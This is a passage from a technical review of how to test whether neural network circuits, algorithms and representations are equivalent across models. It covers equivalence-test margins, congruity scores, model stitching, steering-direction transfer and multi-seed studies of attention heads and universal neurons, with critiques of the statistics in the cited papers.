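The overlap of 0.53 should be compared with the ceiling of 0.58, which leaves a gap of 0.05. Comparing it with chance might suggest that the circuits are the same, because it is ten times the chance level, while comparing it with complete overlap might suggest that they differ, because nearly a third of each circuit is missing from the other. She had decided beforehand that her margin would be a quarter of the lower confidence limit for the ceiling's height above the unrelated task. That height is 0.33, with a lower limit of 0.32, so the margin is 0.08. If the upper 95 per cent limit for the gap is 0.07, it is below the margin, and she can claim that the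 two checkpoints' circuits are equivalent by this measure.

This margin, like the one based on recipe D, shrinks if the measurement lacks assay sensitivity. The margin would be about 0.01 if repeated searches scored only 0.30. She should use different items for the two circuits in every pair, because shared items would make A and B look more alike. She should resample circuits rather than pairs when calculating the confidence limit.

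If the models come from different seeds, their heads do not correspond and have to be matched first. The circuits found in repeated searches of one model must then go through the same matching, or matching will inflate only J_AB. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids matching by computing how much the circuits for each pair of tasks overlap within each model, then checking whether the pairs rank similarly across models.

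The same study compares overlap within and between groups of related tasks. Its permutation test can show that the groups differ, but not that they share circuits.

### A measured gap, with a positive control

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured nearly the same gap, but between kinds of input rather than between models. It used the task from the running example, with words from four frequency bands, rare to common, and with a mixture. Running three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

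| Model | Same band, repeated search | Different bands | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 (0.023 to 0.042) |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 (0.024 to 0.041) |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 (0.010 to 0.022) |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 (0.003 to 0.023) |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 (0.008 to 0.030) |

In the largest model, circuits for different bands overlap by only 0.37, but circuits from repeated searches of the same band overlap by only 0.39, so the low overlap between bands is not strong evidence of separate mechanisms. All five gaps between same-band and different-band overlap are small but significantly above zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues set no margin for treating a gap as negligible, but every interval would fit below 0.05.

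They then tested whether the remaining differences affected performance by adding the edges found for only one band to the edges common to all conditions. The accuracy gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the added edges' own band, with lower confidence limits between 74 and 95 per cent. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy difference between the common edges and the full circuit. Structurally different circuits were nearly interchangeable, although a small advantage for the original band remained under the main form of patching.

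Bayat Makou and colleagues added a *positive control*, a case where a difference is known to exist, to check that the method could detect it. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the opening symbol, the model had to either copy from the text or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. In six models, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged only the copying, and removing the MLPs after that layer damaged only the memorised answers. Repeated circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different rules by 0.21, against 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

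The gap in this control is 0.58, far larger than any gap between frequency bands, but it comes from four-layer models whose circuits were easy to find again. A gap that large is impossible in Pythia-1.4b because repeated searches there overlap by only 0.39. The control shows that the method can work, but a similar control inside Pythia-1.4b would be needed to test it on that model.

The study also shows that a coarse measurement can hide differences. Many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component that contributes an edge to the circuit. Doing so raised the accuracy of the common edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, because it restored connections that the search had removed.

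### A test that assumes what it should show

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether a circuit matches its own model. They examined two circuits built into models by design and four that researchers had discovered in small transformers. Their "equivalence" test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model on an item. If θ is the probability of this, the null hypothesis is

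|θ − ½| < 0.1.

The null hypothesis is therefore that the circuit and the model *are* equivalent, and a circuit passes if the test fails to reject it. This is the reverse of an equivalence test, and it makes passing easier with less data. Suppose a circuit beats the model on only 2 of 10 items. By their formula P is 0.18, so the circuit passes. (The caption to their results table describes ticks as rejections, but the text makes clear that a tick is a pass.)

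The mistake did not lead to a false claim of equivalence here, because all four discovered circuits failed the test. They beat the full model on 3 to 24 per cent of items, and rejecting this null hypothesis is sound evidence that circuit and model differ. The two built-in circuits could not be tested this way, but they count as passing because they perform identically to their models by design.

The passes on the other two strict tests are less secure. One checks whether the model's performance with the circuit removed is still related to the full model's performance. The circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed because the test found no significant relationship (P = 0.67) on 40 texts. The other checks for unnecessary edges, and a circuit passes if the test finds none. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit passes these tests when the null hypothesis is not rejected, and that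 they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real differences.

In their two more flexible tests, rejecting the null hypothesis supports the circuit. One test's null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90 per cent of random circuits. To reject this with 100 random circuits, the candidate has to beat at least 96. Passing the test shows that a circuit is better than chance, but not that it matches the model.

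Reversing the equivalence test makes |θ − ½| ≥ 0.1 the null hypothesis, and TOST would need about 215 items for 80 per cent power if the true θ is ½. But θ is a poor measure of sameness because it ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every item has θ = 0 and fails, while one that scores slightly above it on half the items and far below it on the rest has θ = ½ and passes. Setting a margin on the average difference in score and limiting how often individual items differ by a lot would avoid both problems.

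## Experiments on models whose mechanism is known, and on parts moved between models

Every test of sameness needs a positive control like the one Bayat Makou and colleagues used. It also needs pairs of models known to share a mechanism, to check whether the test detects sameness. The safest way to get both is to write the mechanisms by hand, because then nobody has to infer them from trained networks.

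### When two algorithms count as the same

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for one task and built 100 networks for each. They used these networks to check a test of whether two models carry out the same algorithm. The test does not require a description of the algorithm.

They call a human-readable account of a model's computation an *interpretation*, and every model that fits the account an *implementation* of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. Comparing whole sets of implementations avoids the problem, found by Méloux and colleagues, that a single network can have many valid circuits and interpretations.

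Exact equivalence is too strict in practice, so Sun and Toneva also define a distance between two sets of implementations. This distance, called the Hausdorff distance, is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest member of the other set. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if it is below a margin ε. The definition only works at a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that if researchers could choose the level freely, any two models with identical outputs would count as equivalent.

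Nobody can list every implementation, so they work from the models' activations. Their *representation distance* is the error that remains after the best linear map from one model's activations to the other's, in whichever direction is worse. One of their theorems shows that if the representations are far enough apart, the interpretations must differ. A claim of sameness needs a bound in the other direction, which is

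distance between interpretations ≤ spread₁ + spread₂ + representation distance + error terms,

where each spread is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. If implementations vary widely, the right-hand side is large even when the representation distance is zero. The theory is therefore better at ruling out sameness than at establishing it.

### The congruity score

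The practical test, *Congruity*, compares two models in four steps:

1. Make altered copies of each model by changing components outside its circuit. These changes should leave the mechanism alone, so each copy is another implementation of the same interpretation.
2. Draw two implementations of the first model's interpretation and two of the second's.
3. Score 1 if the first model's two implementations are at least as close to each other, by representation distance, as one of them is to an implementation from the second model. Otherwise score 0. Then do the same starting from the second model.
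4. Repeat this for many rounds. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of rounds that scored 1 in each direction, then

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If both models' implementations come from the same population, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so p₁ and p₂ are both ½ and congruity is 1. If implementations are always closest to other implementations of the same model, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and congruity is 0.

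The formula has a flaw, because p₁ and p₂ can cancel out. Suppose the first model's implementations lie close together at the centre of a sphere in a space with many dimensions, and the second model's are scattered over its surface. The central ones are always closest to each other, so p₁ = 1. Two random points on the surface are about 1.4 radii apart but only one radius from the centre, so p₂ is near 0. Congruity is then close to 1, although the two groups do not overlap at all. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal this. An alternative score,

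1 − (|2p₁ − 1| + |2p₂ − 1|)/2,

equals congruity when p₁ = p₂ but would be near 0 here.

### Six hand-written algorithms

The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms start by sorting the list. One of these then checks that neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The two algorithms that don't start by sorting look for repeated numbers, since ten numbers between 1 and 10 with no repeats must include all ten.

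Sun and Toneva wrote each algorithm in RASP, a programming language that can be compiled into transformer weights. They then trained 100 networks per algorithm, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. The training made each network's internal variables respond to interventions in the same way as the compiled program's variables. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy could not have distinguished the algorithms.

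Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the other two. The score separates the two broad approaches almost completely, and it also seems to reflect a step that the sorting algorithms share. The 0.43 average appears to cover a four-by-four grid that includes each sorting algorithm's comparison with itself. If those four comparisons scored close to 1, different sorting algorithms averaged only about 0.24.

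This test was easy in one respect, because training pushed all 100 networks for each algorithm towards the same compiled program. Their activations may therefore be more alike than those of networks that learned the algorithm independently.

### The same test on published models

Sun and Toneva next compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models of up to 2.9 billion parameters on *indirect-object identification*. In this task, a model should complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier circuit studies had concluded that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models another, so Sun and Toneva treated this grouping as correct. For each model, they made ten implementations by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with those heads' outputs when the two names are swapped. They measured representation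 distance on 200 sentences.

A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2: naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text.

| Comparison | Average congruity |
|---|---|
| Within the sorting algorithms | 0.43 |
| Sorting algorithms and the other two | 0.01 |
| Indirect objects, within each model family | 0.73 and 0.92 |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.13 |
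| GPT-2 naming parts of speech and predicting any token | 0.48 |

The results for indirect objects match the earlier circuit studies, with two exceptions that Sun and Toneva could not explain: Pythia-160M was unusually congruent with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two families differ in training data and architecture as well as in their circuits. A score that depended only on the model family would give much the same result.

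The score also depends on how much the alterations disturb the model. Ten altered copies of one checkpoint share nearly all their weights, so if the alterations are slight, each copy will be closest to the other copies of its own model. Congruity will then be near 0 even for two models with the same mechanism. Stronger alterations move the copies apart and raise the score. A researcher therefore has to choose the alterations in advance, because otherwise she could adjust them until two models looked congruent.

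### Congruity above zero is only a resemblance

Sun and Toneva's null hypothesis is that the two models do not share an interpretation, which is appropriate for supporting a claim of sameness. (Shi and colleagues used the reverse in their equivalence test.) But the hypothesis does not specify how high congruity must be for an interpretation to count as shared, so it is unclear what the data must rule out. If the null hypothesis means a congruity of zero, rejecting it shows only that the models resemble each other more than two completely separate groups would. The sorting algorithms that Sun and Toneva wrote to be different would probably pass this test. If models instead count as the same when their congruity is not significantly below 1, small and noisy experiments will favour a finding of sameness.

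The part-of-speech experiment shows how far above zero a baseline can be. Sun and Toneva used the score for predicting any token, 0.48, as a control, and it is higher than the average within the sorting group. They predicted that sentence-ending punctuation and closing brackets would score higher than the control, and both did. This is more convincing than showing that they scored above zero would have been.

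The confidence intervals also rest on only 20 bootstrap samples, and a standard error estimated from so few can easily be 30 per cent too small or too large. The intervals are symmetric around the estimate, which does not suit a score that cannot exceed 1. When the true congruity is 1, sampling noise can only lower the estimate, so two models drawn from the same population would score about 0.94 on average with 100 independent rounds.

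The remedy is to choose a threshold c beforehand and test

null: congruity ≤ c

alternative: congruity > c.

The researcher claims a shared interpretation only if the lower 95 per cent confidence limit is above the threshold c. Suppose each average for indirect objects had a standard error of 0.05 (an invented figure). The lower limits would be about 0.84 within the more congruent family, 0.65 within the other, and 0.05 between the families. If c were 0, all three comparisons would pass, including the one between families that supposedly use different circuits. If c were 0.8, only the comparison within the more congruent family would pass.

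Researchers can use models with known mechanisms to set the threshold. It should lie above the highest congruity between any two different algorithms and below the scores of networks that share one. The average of 0.43 is too low to be the threshold, because some pairs of sorting algorithms must have scored above it. Given the control score of 0.48, a threshold from small compiled networks may not suit GPT-2, so researchers should build a known difference into a model similar in size to GPT-2.

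### Trained networks that researchers thought they understood

A less artificial check uses small networks that learned a task through training and that researchers have since reverse-engineered. Later work has revised the explanations of the two best-known examples, both from 2023.

Chughtai and colleagues studied networks that combined shuffles by multiplying matrices. They also studied networks that performed addition modulo 113, where the features are *frequencies*, meaning how many times the numbers wrap around a circle. Networks trained from four random seeds learned the frequencies {16, 30, 56}, {43, 49, 52, 53}, {19, 25, 33, 56} and {11, 12, 18}, so only 56 appeared more than once. The matrix algorithm accounted for 95 to 98 per cent of the variance in these networks' output scores. It accounted for much less on some other tasks, with 46 to 68 per cent in three networks that combined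 the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon and 59 per cent in one network that combined shuffles of five objects.

The ablations of that shuffle network identified a part of the output that mattered, but more than one algorithm could have produced that part. The evidence had looked decisive because removing the part that the matrix algorithm predicts raised the loss from almost zero to about 21, and keeping only that part reduced the loss further. In 2024 Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained in the same way and found a different algorithm, built on *cosets*. In modular addition, a coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder, such as 1 and 4, which both leave 1 when divided by 3. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, regard Stander's finding as refuting the claim that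 networks solve all such tasks with the matrix algorithm.

The other example is modular addition as Zhong and colleagues explained it in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Their networks place each number a on a circle at the angle θₐ = 2πfa/n, where n is the modulus and f the frequency. The two proposed algorithms then combine the points for a and b differently:

Clock: (cos(θₐ + θ_b), sin(θₐ + θ_b))

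Pizza: (cos θₐ + cos θ_b, sin θₐ + sin θ_b).

Clock adds the angles, which requires multiplying parts of the two inputs. Pizza adds the points. Their sum lies in the direction halfway between them, and it is closer to the centre the farther apart a and b are on the circle. The distance between a and b should therefore affect a Pizza network's output but not a Clock network's. Zhong and colleagues associated Clock with ordinary attention and Pizza with attention fixed to be uniform.

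### Two algorithms become one

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same more abstract algorithm, much as a program can search a road network in the same order with different data structures for its list of places. They model this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a sum modulo 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because each remainder narrows the answer to a coset and 10 is the only number in both.

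The trained networks are looser, in that a neuron with a given frequency responds to a group of answers that are close together once the circle is reordered to suit that frequency. McCracken and colleagues call this group an *approximate coset*. Each frequency roughly narrows down the answer, and only the right answer fits them all. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of n, and the trained networks matched this closely. McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with simple sine waves in networks of one to four layers, across many training settings, usually without lowering accuracy.

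Several of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that Clock does not arise naturally. They downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had labelled Clock and found that its first layer had the disc shape expected of Pizza, with two dimensions explaining over 99 per cent of the variance. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs each neuron responded to most strongly. The maximum mean discrepancy between the two attention types was 0.034 (0.024 in a figure caption), compared with at least 0.17 between either type and a network that receives the two numbers separately.

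The difference of 0.034 is "highly significant", yet the paper concludes that the two types are nearly the same. Both can be true, but testing the second claim requires a margin, and the paper sets none. A margin of a quarter of the gap to the separate-input network, the fraction used earlier for the invented recipe D, would be about 0.043. The estimated difference is smaller than that, but the paper gives no confidence interval.

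The result depends heavily on the measurement. Zhong and colleagues devised *gradient symmetricity* to tell the algorithms apart. It compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. On this measure, the discrepancy between the attention types is 0.775, against 1.24 or more between either type and the separate-input network. The two types would clearly fail a threshold of a quarter of 1.24, which is 0.31. In their table, Zhong and colleagues call this difference very strong, but in their text they describe the types as very close on every metric.

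The paper also argues that the separate-input network follows the same general method, with a doughnut shape in place of the disc. The paper therefore has no network that uses a different algorithm, so its measurements cannot show what a real difference would look like.

The reinterpretation removed a prominent counterexample to the universality hypothesis, at least for modular addition, although the networks still differ measurably. It also makes these networks harder to use as test cases with a known answer, because a test that called Clock and Pizza the same would have seemed to fail in 2023 but succeed by 2025. Hand-written algorithms are safer controls because their differences do not depend on later analysis.

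### Moving a layer from one model to another

In transfer experiments, researchers take a layer, activation or direction from model A and put it into model B. If model B can use it, the two models must have something in common, but it is hard to determine what.

In *model stitching*, a researcher joins the lower layers of model A to the upper layers of model B through a small connecting layer, trains only that layer, and compares the stitched model's accuracy with B's. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) argued that stitching reveals things that similarity scores such as CKA miss, and concluded that networks from typical training runs can all be stitched to one another. Many later authors took successful stitching to mean that two networks capture similar information.

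Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that this inference can fail. They used images in which each digit had its own background colour. Model A had learned to recognise the colours and model B to recognise the digits by shape, yet stitching A to B gave higher accuracy than B achieved alone.

Some information about shape might have leaked through A, so they replaced the digits with plain patches of colour and trained and tested the connecting layer on those, with a version of B that had only seen greyscale digits. The stitched model was 100 per cent accurate, compared with 99.0 per cent for B on its own task. Even ten clusters of random noise, one for each digit, worked in place of A's activations.

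The connecting layer had simply learned to convert each of the ten colours into an input that B's upper layers classify as a particular digit. Red, for example, becomes an input they classify as 0. Testing on new images does not reveal this, because the new images have the same ten colours.

A connecting layer can also use information in A's activations that does not affect A's behaviour. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) reports nearly perfect stitching even when the layer could pass on only two dimensions, and attributes this to such information.

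*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) proposes a stricter version of model stitching. For each training image, the method starts from random noise and adjusts it until A's activations are almost the same as for the original. If B relies on the same information as A, its activations should also be similar for the two images. The method trains the connecting layer on these artificial images, using B's responses to them as the target, and tests it on real ones. Models that rely on different cues then no longer appear similar.

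They also find that the connecting layer's training target matters. Training the layer to get the right labels is too lenient, for the reasons Smith and colleagues found, while requiring it to reproduce B's activations exactly is too strict, because this penalises differences that have no effect on B's later layers. As a compromise, they match B's activations in every layer from the join to the one before the output.

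### Moving a direction from one model to another

A *steering direction* is a direction in activation space that changes a model's output in a particular way when added to the activations. Two models' activation spaces have different axes and often different sizes, so moving a direction between them also requires a fitted map.

Directions moved from one model to another often still work. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved directions from small Llama 3 models to a larger one and found similar effects in most cases. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with directions from a smaller model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved directions that make a model reply in another language from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 9-billion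 one. For some languages the transferred direction worked about as well as the larger model's own, and for others it hardly worked. An average over languages would hide this difference, so researchers should report the result for each language.

The map is less likely to create these successes if it was fitted without examples of the concept being tested. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits its maps on texts that exclude those that define the concepts. The paper points out that a transfer still tests only what a direction does in the target model, not whether the two representations are identical.

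### A null hypothesis and a margin for transfer

The main danger of fitting a linear map between models is its flexibility. A map between two layers of width 768 has about 590,000 adjustable numbers. If a researcher fits it to fewer than 768 words, it can usually send each word's direction in model A to any direction in model B, even if she paired the words at random. Success on the fitted words is therefore not evidence that the models share a mechanism.

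*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) has a good design for testing a map that carries directions from one model to another. It fits the map on some words and tests it on others that share no word stem with them. The map can rotate directions but not stretch them, so it cannot match two sets of directions that are arranged differently. The controls include a random direction, the receiving model's own direction, and a map fitted after shuffling the word pairings.

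Suppose the researcher in the running example tries this on one checkpoint from recipe A and one from recipe B. She measures how much each direction raises the share of B's outputs that use a given word.

| Direction added to B (invented data) | Average effect on 60 held-out words |
|---|---|
| B's own direction | 0.50 |
| A's direction, moved by the fitted map | 0.44 |
| A's direction, moved by a map fitted to shuffled pairs | 0.10 |
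| Random direction | 0.02 |

An ordinary test could show that 0.44 is above 0.10, so the map carries real information about the words. A claim of sameness also requires a non-inferiority test of the shortfall from B's own direction:

null: own effect − transferred effect ≥ δ

alternative: own effect − transferred effect < δ.

She had decided to set δ at a quarter of the lower confidence limit for the gap between B's own direction and the shuffled map. That gap is 0.40, with a lower limit of 0.36, so δ is 0.09. The shortfall is 0.06. If it varies between words with a standard deviation of 0.12, its upper 95 per cent limit is about 0.086, which is below δ, so the transfer passes. She should repeat the experiment from B to A, since B might be able to use A's directions even if A cannot use B's.

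A researcher can apply the same kind of test to stitching. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) defines *excess stitching risk* as the stitched model's error minus the error of one of the original models, and she could set a margin on this difference. But Smith and colleagues' colour model would pass at any margin, because it made fewer errors than the model it was stitched to. She therefore also needs a control that should fail, such as an untrained network in place of A. Where possible, she should hold out whole classes as well as individual images when fitting the map.

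The layer at which she joins the models also matters. Recipe D's models relay the earlier sequence in steps and recipe A's do not, but near the output both hold the same prediction for the next word, so a transfer there could succeed perfectly even though the mechanisms differ. She should make the transfer at a layer where D has completed only part of the relay, and check that moving activations between A and D fails there before relying on a success between A and B.

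## Studies that retrain one recipe from many seeds

Retraining one recipe from many seeds shows how similar its runs usually are, which is the most similarity to expect between its runs and those of another recipe. If the attention heads in two runs of recipe A have an average similarity of 0.75, then a similarity of 0.75 between a run of A and a run of recipe B, which uses a different optimiser, is not evidence that the optimiser changed anything.

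The design holds the architecture, data and settings fixed, but a seed can still control more than one thing. In the Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues assembled, each new seed changed both the starting weights and the contents of the training batches. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so no two of these runs saw the same sequences. At 160 million parameters, they also released three runs that vary only the data order and three that vary only the starting weights, which is enough for a rough idea of how much each contributes to the differences between runs.

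### Attention heads in 1,210 runs

Bali and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these cover every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), optimiser (one of two) and whether the model has MLP blocks. They trained each of these 50 times. The other two configurations are GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, trained five times with each optimiser.

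For each token in a prompt, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. Bali and colleagues treat all of a head's weights on a prompt as one long vector and compare two heads by the cosine of their vectors, averaged over 100 prompts. They choose one run as the anchor, match each of its heads to the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, and average those similarities. This average is the head's *stability*. The method doesn't require aligning the models' internal axes, because the weights refer to tokens, which are the same in every run.

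The drop in stability mentioned earlier, from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, comes from the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLP blocks. Stability then rises again towards the output. The other 8- and 12-layer models show the same dip around the middle, and it is larger in deeper models. Letting a head match heads in any layer raised the scores slightly but did not change the pattern.

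These scores are hard to read without a floor. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, and another looks only at the previous token. They do quite different things, but for a prompt of T tokens their cosine is

√(H/T), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T,

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute this to greater variability in how tokens interact. At least part of the drop could come from the score itself.

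Taking the best match inflates the scores further, probably by different amounts in different layers. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single run and found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another, while those in the middle are more distinct. A good match is easier to find when a layer's heads are alike, which may be part of why the first layer scores close to 1.0. A fairer measure would subtract each head's similarity to its closest neighbour in its own layer and run, and the dip might then shrink or disappear.

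Using a single anchor also wastes most of the 50 runs. All 49 comparisons share the anchor, so anything unusual about it never averages out. In the simple model of pair scores used earlier, with both standard deviations at 0.03, the average over the 49 comparisons has a standard error of 0.031, while the average over all 1,225 pairs would have one of 0.009. Even the ten pairs from five runs would give 0.028, slightly better than the anchor design. The dip is better supported than any single number, because it recurs in configurations with different anchors.

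Two further findings have weaker support. Bali and colleagues report that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers. They ablated the heads of one anchor run and, within each layer, correlated the heads' stability with the damage. With 8 heads in a layer, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be significant, and they describe theirs as small and noisy. The finding that the residual stream is more stable than the heads comes from comparing CKA scores for the stream with best-match cosines for the heads, and the two scales have different floors.

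For the small models, the strongest claim of sameness is for heads that have a close match in every other run. By the bound for n successes in n runs, 49 matches out of 49 mean that at most 6 per cent of runs lack a counterpart to the anchor head. The average near 1.0 suggests that many first-layer heads meet this standard, but the claim covers only which tokens the heads attend to, not how they use the information from those tokens. GPT-2-small has only four other runs, so even if a head has a match in all four, up to 53 per cent of runs could lack a counterpart.

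### "No significant difference" between optimisers

Half of the configurations use the optimiser Adam and half use AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (*weight decay*). AdamW clearly raised head stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, but made little difference in the shallow models with MLP blocks. Bali and colleagues suspect that unchecked weight growth makes heads less reproducible. In all 18 configurations with at least four layers, the layers with larger query weights (which help determine which tokens a head attends to) tended to be less stable, although the correlations ranged from −0.96 to −0.03.

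They also say that AdamW achieves this "with no significant difference in performance", and conclude that it involves no trade-off. This is a claim of equivalence, but the paper sets no margin and reports no equivalence test. Its appendix plots the models' perplexities without listing a value for each run, so readers would have to compute the values from the public weights before applying TOST. If the two optimisers perform equally well, 50 runs of each give an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence at a margin of about 0.6 times the standard deviation between runs. With five runs of each, as for GPT-2-small, the margin would have to be about 2.1 standard deviations for the same chance.

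The effect on stability matters for the running example, because recipes A and B also differ only in their optimiser. Suppose that heads match with an average score of 0.72 between runs of A, 0.84 between runs of B, and 0.77 between a run of A and a run of B (invented data). The score of 0.77 is above A's ceiling of 0.72, so B's runs look more like A than A's own runs do, but it is far enough below B's ceiling of 0.84 that the optimiser seems to have changed the heads a good deal. The average of the two ceilings is 0.78, only 0.01 above the score between recipes. Calculating this gap requires retraining both recipes.

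### Ten Pythia runs at each size

Van der Wal and colleagues also measured how often runs agree on individual answers, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Fully trained runs of the same size had similar accuracy, but their agreement with the original run was only about 0.5. If there are four equally common answers, two runs with κ = 0.5 give the same answer to about 62 per cent of questions. Models from two different recipes that agree at κ = 0.5 may therefore be as alike as models from two seeds of one recipe.

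Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had barely begun to learn. Van der Wal and colleagues think the models were all choosing the same wrong default answer. A researcher who compared models at that stage could easily mistake their agreement for evidence of a shared mechanism.

Their rule flags a run as an outlier if it is more than two standard deviations from the average of the ten runs on a task. This can miss runs that fail together. If eight runs scored the same and two were equally poor, each poor run would be only 1.9 standard deviations from the average. So there were at least two outliers at the largest size. Two in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6 to 51 per cent. At each smaller size, where the rule flagged none, up to 26 per cent of runs could still be outliers.

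*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studies heads that attend to the previous token, using nine of the ten runs at each of four model sizes. Such a head is one half of an *induction circuit*, the standard mechanism for continuing a repeated sequence and the kind of circuit in the running example. Trott measured each head's average attention to the previous token at 16 points in training and recorded the highest value in each run at each point.

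This attention rose at about the same time in every size of model, around step 1,000. Its location was less predictable. In the smallest models, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott argues that "the same circuit" can refer to five kinds of correspondence, and that a claim should specify which ones it covers.

| Correspondence | What the two models have in common | Evidence for previous-token heads |
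|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Attention pattern only; Trott did not test the heads' effect on predictions |
| Developmental | Components that appear at the same stage of training | Strong |
| Positional | Components at the same absolute or relative depth | Limited |
| Relational | Components that interact with others in the same way | Not tested |
| Configurational | Components in the same region of weight space | Not tested |

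In Trott's view, only the first kind of correspondence is strictly necessary, but each of the others makes a claim of sameness more convincing. Each kind is a separate estimand, so each needs its own margin. Trott expects a mechanism to recur across models if it works directly on tokens and helps with the training objective, as induction circuits do. Mechanisms defined by abstract human concepts are less promising.

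Trott's evidence on timing includes correlations between the runs' training curves, which averaged 0.99 for runs of the same size and 0.95 for runs of different sizes. Correlation is a weak test here, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The correlation between sizes was high even though the larger models' curves began to rise earlier, climbed more steeply and peaked higher. The regression that compares these correlations treats all pairs of runs as independent, which makes its standard errors too small. Its main result, that runs of the same size are more alike, would probably survive a correction, since the difference is 25 times the reported standard error.

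An equivalence test could compare the step at which attention first rises, with a margin such as a factor of two. The early checkpoints could not support a much stricter margin, because the step number doubles from one to the next. Even if the heads appeared in all nine runs at a given size, that result would still be consistent with 28 per cent of runs at that size lacking one.

### Neurons that recur across runs

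Individual neurons offer a stricter test than whole layers. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared one run of GPT-2 with four others from different seeds. For each neuron, they found the neuron in each other run whose activity correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing the other run's neurons within each layer, and subtracted the second score from the first:

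excess = average over runs of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a mixed one).

The mixing preserves most of a layer's information but destroys the identity of individual neurons. It therefore provides a baseline that accounts for there being thousands of candidate neurons. Bali and colleagues' score has no such baseline. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess over the baseline was above 0.5, though they noted that no threshold has a principled basis. In GPT-2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or just over 1 per cent. The share was about the same in a Pythia model and 4 per cent in GPT-2-small. The universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected if each responds to a single property of the text.

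The other 96 to 99 per cent of neurons may still carry information that is present in other runs, because this method would miss information that is held in one neuron in one run and spread over several in another.

The main follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), tracks the universal neurons of GPT-2-small during training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7 per cent at step 100,000 to 5.7 per cent at step 300,000, and over 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The share depends more on the threshold for calling a neuron universal than on training time. At step 300,000, it was 11.3 per cent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 per cent with 0.6. The study appears to use the same five public runs as Gurnee and colleagues, so it cannot count as an independent replication.

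Nandan and colleagues also found that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. The second result needs checking, because it would mean that the model hardly uses about 94 per cent of its neurons.

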